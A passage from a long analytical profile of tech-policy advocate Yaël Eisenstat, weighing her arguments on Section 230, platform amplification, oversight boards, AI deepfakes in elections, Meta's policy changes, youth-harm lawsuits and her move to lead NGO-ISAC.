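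The free-speech objection is that choosing what to show people is a form of editing. A company that could be sued over any recommendation would stop recommending contentious material, including accurate reporting about a disputed election, because it could not check everything in advance. FIRE, a free-speech group, opposes a recent Senate bill that would remove immunity when algorithms amplify harmful content. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, reviewed the common complaints about Section 230 and dismissed as "illegitimate" the complaint that the law gives platforms unrestricted "freedom of reach."

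The word "amplify" is also hard to apply in practice. Any service with more posts than a person can read has to put them in some order, and even a chronological feed favors people who post constantly. A workable law would need to define a neutral baseline for measuring amplification and spare small services, which cannot afford many lawsuits. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, credits Section 230 with letting sites of all kinds host users' speech while remaining free to remove what they find objectionable.

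Eisenstat replies that platforms can reduce harm without becoming "arbiters of truth." In the talk, she suggested that Facebook rank posts by something other than engagement, stop using the same personalization for politics as for sneakers, hold some content for review before it goes viral, and stop recommending hate groups, conspiracy theorists and "in some cases even our president." The first two measures avoid judging individual claims, but the last two require somebody to review the held posts and decide who counts as a conspiracy theorist. InfluenceWatch goes too far when it describes her program as censorship and a call for laws restricting speech. Her proposals would leave posts up and hold platforms legally accountable for spreading them. But she did want Facebook to limit the reach of some lawful speech, and her critics are entitled to object to that.

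A larger gap in her proposal is that lies about elections and expressions of hatred are mostly legal in the United States, so platforms would often not be liable for them even without immunity. Updating Section 230 would help the election worker, who has a defamation claim, but it would not give anyone a claim over the slow polarization she describes in her TED talk.

### Courts and Congress

Federal courts disagree on whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed can be expression that the First Amendment protects. The appeals court in Philadelphia then reasoned, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, that if recommendations are the company's own speech, Section 230 does not protect them. It let a mother sue over a "blackout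 challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. In 2025 the appeals court in Richmond ruled that Section 230 did protect recommendations in *M.P. v. Meta*, a case about the radicalization of the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church.

*Anderson* is close to Eisenstat's position, but if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the company can raise a First Amendment defense even though it loses its Section 230 defense.

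Plaintiffs have had more success with claims about product design. Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part III* argues that any claim that depends on the harmful content of a user's post treats the platform as a publisher, even if the plaintiff calls the recommendation the platform's own conduct. It considers product liability claims more promising because they can avoid depending on the content. Hendrix reported in *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech* that juries in New Mexico and California found technology companies liable in 2026 for harm to young users. Meta was a defendant in both cases and Google in one. These verdicts concern children's safety and addictive design, and applying the same approach to political content would extend it considerably.

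Proposals in Congress have gone further than Eisenstat's. Lanier and Stanger supported a 2024 draft that would have ended Section 230 on a fixed date, arguing that algorithmic amplification is "a product, not a public service." They share her distinction but would act on it through repeal. In November 2025, Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly proposed the narrower bill that FIRE opposes. Representative Harriet Hageman followed with a bill that she called reform and Techdirt called repeal. Section 230 was still in force in February 2026, 30 years after it became law.

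### Tech exceptionalism and transparency

In February 2022, Eisenstat and Nils Gilman, an executive at the Berggruen Institute and an editor of Noema, made a broader case for regulation in *The Myth of Tech Exceptionalism*. They argued that technology companies escape ordinary rules by claiming to be unlike any earlier industry. They wrote that companies defend themselves by saying that their products already do more good than harm, and that future inventions will make up for any damage done today.

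To counter the claim about present benefits, they quoted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, who had compared social media to cars, which he said kill people but create more value than they destroy. Governments regulate cars heavily, so the comparison supports regulating social media too. On future benefits, they pointed out that calling a company "tech" brings it money as well as leniency. Tesla sold less than 3 percent of the world's cars, yet investors valued it above Toyota, Volkswagen, Ford and several others combined. They argued that young companies use the label to raise their share price and large ones use it to keep regulators away.

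The essay is persuasive about the double standard, but it overreaches when it says that a product's benefits should have "no relevance" to whether and how government regulates it. US regulators approve drugs by weighing benefits against risks, and agencies routinely estimate what a major rule will cost. The essay is stronger when it argues that elected governments, not companies, should do the weighing. It also concedes that social media is the "hardest case," since there is no older industry whose rules it could simply adopt, and it does not say what rules social media should have.

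Eisenstat thinks transparency has to come first because lawmakers need to be able to examine platforms' systems to write good rules for them. In *Breaking Open Tech's Black Box* (2023), she asked Congress to make platforms disclose how they enforce their policies and run their advertising, and to give researchers and outside auditors access to data. She supported the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill covering recommendation engines, ad libraries and widely seen posts, and wanted it to also address generative AI. She wrote that smaller companies would need lighter obligations. Congress did not pass the bill.

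The feed experiments support her position on researcher access. Academics could run the 2020 studies only because Meta agreed to them. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used shows researchers what appears on a user's screen, but not how the company chose it.

Eisenstat's model for disclosure was California's AB 587, a 2022 law that made platforms publish their content policies and report how they enforced them. She praised it for respecting the First Amendment, but in 2024 a federal appeals court found that its requirements to report on categories such as hate speech and disinformation were probably unconstitutional, and California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned of constitutional problems with mandatory transparency, as the Bipartisan Policy Center noted. Requiring platforms to give data to researchers, or to report how a feed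 ranks posts, may be easier to defend than requiring a company to explain its views on hate speech. Eisenstat returned to the shortcomings of existing law in another Tech Policy Press article, "Yesterday's Legislation is Failing Us in the Fight Against Tech-Fueled Violence."

### Two oversight boards

In 2018 Zuckerberg responded to demands for accountability by proposing an independent body, a kind of supreme court, to hear appeals against Facebook's decisions about posts. Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for it, according to Platformer's *Facebook's Supreme Court arrives*, and recruited legal scholars, a former Danish prime minister and a Nobel laureate. The Oversight Board could overrule Facebook on individual posts, but at first it could consider only posts that Facebook had removed. It had up to 90 days to decide a case, and it would not rule on any before the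 2020 election.

On September 25, 2020, about 25 critics of Facebook announced the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a rival to the oversight board the company was creating. *While Facebook works to create an oversight board* (Solon, 2020) listed Eisenstat among the members, along with the journalist Maria Ressa, the scholar Shoshana Zuboff and the president of the NAACP. The British journalist Carole Cadwalladr had organized the group through her advocacy organization, The Citizens, and called it "an emergency response" to the election. Another member was Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, which Eisenstat joined two years later.

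Eisenstat's objection to the official board follows from her TED talk, in which she accused Facebook of tinkering with content policy while ignoring "how the entire machine is designed and monetized." The board can decide whether to restore a deleted photograph, but it has no say over ranking, recommendations or ad targeting. She later wrote about the board's review of Trump's suspension in the Daily Beast, under a subtitle that described the process as being about "Facebook's power" and not his free speech. CJR reported that Nathalie Maréchal of the research group Ranking Digital Rights similarly thought the board was mostly a distraction from the company's business model.

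The rival group planned weekly public meetings on political ads, militias, conspiracy theories and the amplification of disinformation. It had no power over Facebook and heard no appeals. It worked through the media, and according to Podbean its members later campaigned about the election and vaccine misinformation. Axios' *Facebook critics take on its Oversight Board* (2020) described a pitch deck, apparently the project's, that promised "stunts, viral video, celebrity endorsement and skillful media management."

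Facebook's spokesman called the project "mostly longtime critics creating a new channel for existing criticisms." The company also phoned people at the Omidyar Network, the investment firm linked to The Citizens' funding. Two people familiar with the calls told Solon that a Facebook executive complained that the project undermined the company's own board. Facebook confirmed the calls but described them as an appeal to a shared goal. Alan Rusbridger, a former Guardian editor and a member of Facebook's board, said of the competition, "The more the merrier." Kate Klonick, a law professor who had studied Facebook's board, thought the rival's name was misleading and that the official board was becoming independent and robust.

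Klonick was right about the name, and critics were right that the official board's powers were limited. CJR's *Facebook’s Supreme Court starts to hear its first cases* (2020) reported that the board's first cases, chosen from more than 20,000 submissions, included breast cancer photographs and a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels, but no dispute about the US election. In April 2021, the board gained the power to review posts that Facebook had left up, but it still could not control the company's broader policies. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking program and loosen its hate speech rules, the board could not stop it. Three months later, the board criticized the company for acting hastily.

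## The Anti-Defamation League, NYU and NGO-ISAC

In September 2022 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) hired Eisenstat as a vice president to run its Center for Technology and Society. The ADL is an American Jewish organization that has campaigned against antisemitism and other bigotry since 1913. After almost four years of fellowships and advisory posts, she again had a staff, and technology companies took her new employer seriously.

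The ADL had opened the center in Silicon Valley in 2017 to work on online hate. Cohen and Kane (2024), in *Top Executive Leaves ADL Over CEO’s Praise of Elon Musk*, reported for the magazine Jewish Currents that the staff first tried to build a machine-learning tool for spotting antisemitic posts. They later turned to research and advising companies on their hate speech rules. A former employee said the ADL's name got the staff into meetings with Google and TikTok, and that platforms sometimes changed their practices as a result. Another said Eisenstat was especially interested in the business model behind social media and wanted to hold companies accountable for recommending harmful content.

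Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, about a month after Eisenstat started at the ADL. In November 2022 the ADL and eight other groups began an advertising boycott of the site, citing more extremist activity there. By December, ADL researchers were reporting that antisemitic content on Twitter had risen by more than 60 percent. Eisenstat told The New York Times that month that Musk had "emboldened racists, homophobes and antisemites."

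Cohen and Kane do not explain how the researchers arrived at the 60 percent figure. Antisemitic posts can increase because a company enforces its rules less or because news events provoke them. That fall, the rapper Ye repeatedly made antisemitic remarks in public. The figure fits Eisenstat's criticism of Musk but does not show how much of the increase his policies caused.

### Two explanations for her departure

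Eisenstat announced in early January 2024 that she was leaving the ADL after 15 months. JNS's *ADL vice president resigns after three others who left tech team* quotes her LinkedIn post. She wrote that, with the US election near, she would join the researcher Laura Edelson at Cybersecurity for Democracy and work full time on protecting democracy online. She said she was proud of her team's research and of the company policies it had helped change. An ADL spokesperson gave the same reason for her departure and added that she could not have worked only on elections there.

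A current ADL employee, who asked for anonymity, told Cohen and Kane that Eisenstat left because the chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, kept praising Musk. In October 2022, Greenblatt had called Musk the "Henry Ford of our time" on television. In November 2023, Musk endorsed a post that accused Jews of driving hatred of white people, and Greenblatt condemned him. Days later, Musk said X would suspend users who wrote "decolonization" or "from the river to the sea," and Greenblatt thanked him for his "leadership in fighting hate." The ADL's spokesperson said the organization criticized Musk when he was wrong and credited him when he was right.

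Some of the evidence makes the employee's explanation plausible. The employee and a former colleague said that Eisenstat had talked Greenblatt out of inviting Musk to speak at the ADL's 2022 summit, and her public comments on X were plainly at odds with his. Three members of her staff had already quit over the ADL's policies after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. But the claim about her motive comes from one anonymous person, and neither article quotes her giving Musk as a reason. The reason she did give fits her next role, since by the end of March she was leading a group of experts on election violence, though she may have had both reasons.

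### Generative AI and elections

Eisenstat had done some election work at the ADL. In November 2023 she sent a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on elections. *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) introduced the forum as a discussion of how to equip democracy for AI. In *Written Statement*, Eisenstat (2023) argued that social media's recommendation systems already spread inflammatory posts, that new AI tools made such posts easier to produce, and that companies had meanwhile cut the teams that enforced their rules.

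She cited three recent fake videos. One, from October 2023, showed Jill Biden denouncing her husband's support for Israel. In another, President Biden seemed to announce a military draft for the war in Ukraine, and the activist Jack Posobiec told viewers only after about 45 seconds that his producers had made it. The third, which people connected with a white supremacist network had shared, showed the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz making antisemitic claims.

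She asked AI developers to label artificial content clearly and to keep records of the harmful fakes they detect and how they respond. She did not expect voluntary measures to be enough, so she also wanted lawmakers to require regular public reports on AI systems and to consider making companies assess risks and test for dangerous behavior before release. She urged lawmakers to update the laws on election interference and on harassment of election officials, and to examine whether AI companies' business models enabled such harm. Finally, she recommended more public education, including media literacy in schools.

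She also warned against expecting one AI system to protect every election, citing her Facebook superiors' objection that her plan for political ads did not "scale globally."

The statement is more specific about reporting and testing than about accountability. She said companies lacked sufficient incentives to protect the public, but did not say when an AI company should be liable for what its users make. Part of her evidence linking antisemitism to election denial is also weak. She noted that nearly one in five Americans believed QAnon conspiracy theories and that the same share believed six or more antisemitic tropes, but these may not be the same people.

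In her April 2024 interview with PEN America, Eisenstat said she worried less about fake videos changing millions of votes than about people no longer trusting anything because they knew such videos existed. A candidate recorded saying something horrible could call the recording fake, and journalists might never fully remove the doubt, even if they proved it was real. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend." She had no complete answer for journalists, who need to say when they cannot verify a recording but, by doing so, risk teaching readers to distrust the news as well.

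She was more definite about what platforms could do, and wanted them to add more "friction," meaning small delays that give people time to think before they share something. In October 2020 Twitter asked users whether they had read an article before sharing it, and prompted them to add a comment. She believed this slowed the spread of false information, but Twitter stopped doing it after the election. She blamed a business model that depends on people continuing to scroll.

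### Two reports on political violence

Cybersecurity for Democracy brings together researchers from several universities to study how algorithms and AI tools affect large online networks. Eisenstat worked on policy there, first as a senior fellow and later as director of policy and impact. By June 2026 the group had renamed itself the Cybersafety Research Center.

On March 26, 2024, a working group met to discuss how platforms could avoid contributing to violence around that year's election. Eisenstat set out the group's seven recommendations in *Preventing Tech-Fueled Political Violence* (2024), written with Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, and Daniel Kreiss, a communication scholar at the University of North Carolina. The group asked platforms to plan for crises, hire enough staff, and enforce rules on election denial and threats all year, not only before a vote, with no exemptions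 for politicians or other prominent users. It also asked companies to explain their important decisions, share data with researchers, and set up an industry body similar to the one they already use against terrorism.

The last proposal addressed a complaint she made when the report came out. *How social media can avoid fueling another Jan. 6*, from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, quotes her saying that companies lack "true cross-company threat analysis," so "they continue to act surprised." The advice on preparation is the easiest to defend, because a company can rehearse its response to a riot without deciding which political claims are false, as it must when enforcing rules on election denial. The demand to treat politicians like everyone else revisited the exemption she had opposed at Facebook.

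An essay for Just Security expressed doubt that companies would listen. It said that Eisenstat and Kreiss had gathered a similar group before the 2020 election, that platforms had largely ignored its advice, and that this failure "helped create the context" for the attack on the Capitol.

Two years later they had even less hope of cooperation. In *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do*, Eisenstat and Hendrix (2026) introduced a second report, with nine recommendations, and predicted that platforms would not match their 2020 or 2024 preparations before the November midterms. Companies had laid off thousands of safety staff. The new report put more emphasis on protecting threatened officials and election workers, temporarily slowing inflammatory posts in a crisis, and stopping anyone from earning money from incitement. They said part of their purpose was to create a public record, so that after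 an attack no company could say it had not seen the danger coming.

Eisenstat and Hendrix say that attackers are responsible for their own actions and that polarization has many causes. But they cite the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and the arson attack on the home of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, as cases with a "clear nexus" to the perpetrators' use of social media. Most young American men use social media, so such a connection does not show that a platform made an attack more likely.

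### Telegram ads on Facebook and Instagram

Eisenstat also co-wrote a small study of ads. In August 2024 French authorities arrested Pavel Durov, chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, over illegal activity on the app. *Don’t click this link* (McCoy, Edelson and Eisenstat, 2024) examined whether Meta was selling ads that led people to such activity. On August 28 the three researchers searched Meta's Ad Library for active US ads with Telegram links and read the 50 most recent.

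Meta had already removed two of the 50 ads. Another 32, or 64 percent of the total, appeared to break its advertising rules. Seven more probably did, but the researchers chose not to visit the linked sites to confirm this. The remaining nine raised no concern. Nine of the suspect ads were for drugs, one may have promoted child sexual abuse material, and the others were gambling and financial scams.

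They proposed that Meta review ads with Telegram links more closely before running them. Because the link alone would trigger the review, Meta would not need software that could recognize every kind of drug ad or scam.

The authors examined only fifty ads from one day and did not compare them with ads that had no Telegram link, so they could not say how much riskier a Telegram link makes an ad. Their recommendation does not depend on that figure, because reviewers would be using their time well if they found violations in most of the ads they checked.

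NYU Tandon's *A telltale clue reveals shady ads on Facebook and Instagram* credits all three authors with leading the study, and Eisenstat presented it to the public. In Marketplace's *Telegram-linked ads on Meta platforms may promote illegal activity, report finds* (2024), she said that a similar search two weeks later had produced the same kinds of ads. She said Meta's failure to act appeared to be "willful negligence." That charge was premature, because she also said the group had published its findings without contacting Meta directly. She praised the company for having an ad library at all, since the researchers could not run the same test on platforms without one.

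### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

In January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Users would write notes on misleading posts instead, as they do on X. WFIN's *Why Zuckerberg killed fact-checking as he keeps cozying up to Trump* quotes him as saying the company wanted to make fewer mistakes, simplify its rules and restore free expression. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created.

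Eisenstat did not believe Zuckerberg. In The Bulwark's *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy*, she described the changes as an attempt to appease Trump. According to NYU Tandon's summary of the article, which has the same title, she thought Zuckerberg wanted Trump's help against regulators, and she expected extremism and hateful content to increase. The timing supports her suspicion but does not prove his motive. Others supported the changes on principle, and Columbia Journalism Review noted that some free-speech groups applauded them.

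Eisenstat had once asked why Facebook did not fact-check its ads, but she warned that the argument over the loss of fact-checking drew attention away from the bigger problem of how Meta's algorithms amplified harmful posts. This view was consistent with her TED talk, and it is sensible because fact-checkers can examine only a small share of posts, while the ranking system affects everything people see.

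Her prediction has some support. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports a 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found a fourfold rise in threats and hate speech after the change. The center campaigns against social media companies, so independent research would be more convincing. Meta also switched off much of its automated detection of harmful posts and showed people more political content, so the end of fact-checking cannot explain the whole increase.

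### Children and product design

From late 2025 Eisenstat wrote more about harm to children, an area in which lawsuits were advancing faster than any political reform she had supported. Massachusetts had sued Meta for designing Instagram to be addictive to minors and for misleading the public about their safety. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it. Cybersecurity for Democracy joined EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) in support of the state, and Eisenstat explained the brief's argument in CommonWealth Beacon with Edelson and the lawyer Megan Iorio.

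They begin with what they call the moderator's dilemma. If removing some bad posts made a company responsible for all the others, it would have to inspect everything, stop moderating, or stop hosting users' posts. They argue that Congress passed Section 230 to prevent this. In their view, the law should therefore block a lawsuit only if the company could avoid liability only by checking all users' posts and removing the illegal ones, and the lawsuit blames it simply for publishing or moderating those posts.

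Infinite scroll, which loads new posts as long as a person keeps scrolling, does not meet that test. Meta could add a stopping point without reading any posts. The paper applies the same reasoning to autoplay and the timing of notifications. It also examines patents in which technology companies described goals such as longer use and more return visits, regardless of content.

A defender of Meta could rightly point out that the posts contribute to the harm too, since nobody scrolls for hours through an empty feed. But the brief's test considers what a company would have to change, not everything that contributed to the harm. This makes the design argument easier to apply than Eisenstat's earlier one about amplification, because a court does not need to decide which posts a platform should have promoted. The design argument also covers fewer harms, since adding a stopping point to the feed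 would do little for an election worker defamed by a viral lie.

In March 2026, Meta lost cases in Los Angeles and New Mexico over harm to young users. The New Mexico jury also found that the company had misled consumers about safety. In *For Meta, The Mask Is Off*, Eisenstat called the verdicts a landmark because ordinary people had finally seen Meta's internal documents. She predicted appeals and mixed results in later cases, and thought financial penalties would change companies' behavior sooner than Congress would.

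She was not a neutral observer of the New Mexico case, since Damon McCoy, her center's co-director, and Arturo Béjar, a fellow there and a former Meta manager, both testified. She also wrote that the state had modeled its undercover tests on an investigation her team ran with The Wall Street Journal. Her account is useful on how the evidence reached the jury, but she exaggerates the result when she calls Meta "guilty" and says the trials proved its knowledge "beyond a doubt." These were civil cases, which require less proof than criminal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the California finding more accurately, saying that the jury found Meta negligent and found that its defective design was a substantial factor in the harm.

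According to Fortune (2026), Béjar testified against Meta again in August, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the company to trial in federal court.

In May 2026 Eisenstat opened the Global Digital Rights Forum in Barcelona, which the Spanish government organized with a local technology foundation, according to Mobile World Capital Barcelona's *The Digital Rights Forum will gather global leaders*. She spoke about who is accountable for the effects of social media on democracy, and she had given a speech with the same title in Seoul the year before. The organizers quote her as saying that algorithms will continue to fuel disinformation as long as companies design them "to keep us hooked." She asked for more transparency about how they work.

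### Running NGO-ISAC

On November 4, 2026, the day after the midterm elections, Eisenstat became chief executive of the NGO Information Sharing and Analysis Center (NGO-ISAC). On its home page, NGO-ISAC said she had 25 years' experience of "protecting people under threat." Security specialists at nonprofits, led by Nick Levay of the Council on Foreign Relations, founded NGO-ISAC in 2016, when banks and hospitals already had similar centers.

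At most NGO-ISAC members, one person handles security alongside other work. Suppose a human rights group receives an email that links to a fake login page. The group reports the attack, and NGO-ISAC's analysts describe it in a plain-language weekly briefing. A newsroom that receives the same email then knows not to enter its passwords, and it can ask the human rights group what to do next. NGO-ISAC also offers training, individual coaching and an annual conference.

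Volunteers ran NGO-ISAC for its first seven years. It had 49 members at the end of 2018 and hired its first full-time staff in 2024, when its membership nearly doubled. By 2026 it had more than 500 member organizations and more than 80 technology partners.

NGO-ISAC's best-known case began when members shared information about Star Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The hackers had spent nearly two years sending deceptive emails to more than 30 civil society organizations. In October 2024 Microsoft and NGO-ISAC sued, and a court let Microsoft seize 66 of the hackers' internet domains. The Justice Department seized another 41.

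Eisenstat had spent the previous eight years pressing technology companies to change their products, and a public quarrel could help. At NGO-ISAC, her opponents are hackers, and technology companies provide money, information and technical help. Google and Microsoft are sponsors, and Google owns YouTube, which the Los Angeles jury also found liable. The home page does not list Meta as a sponsor. She can still criticize platforms, but she now has partnerships to protect, and more than 500 organizations depend on them.

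In some ways the job is closer to her first career, since intelligence analysts also turn scattered reports into warnings that others can act on. NGO-ISAC works with government agencies, which could be awkward for her because the Trump administration publicly revoked her security clearance in 2025. There is no sign, however, that the job requires a clearance.
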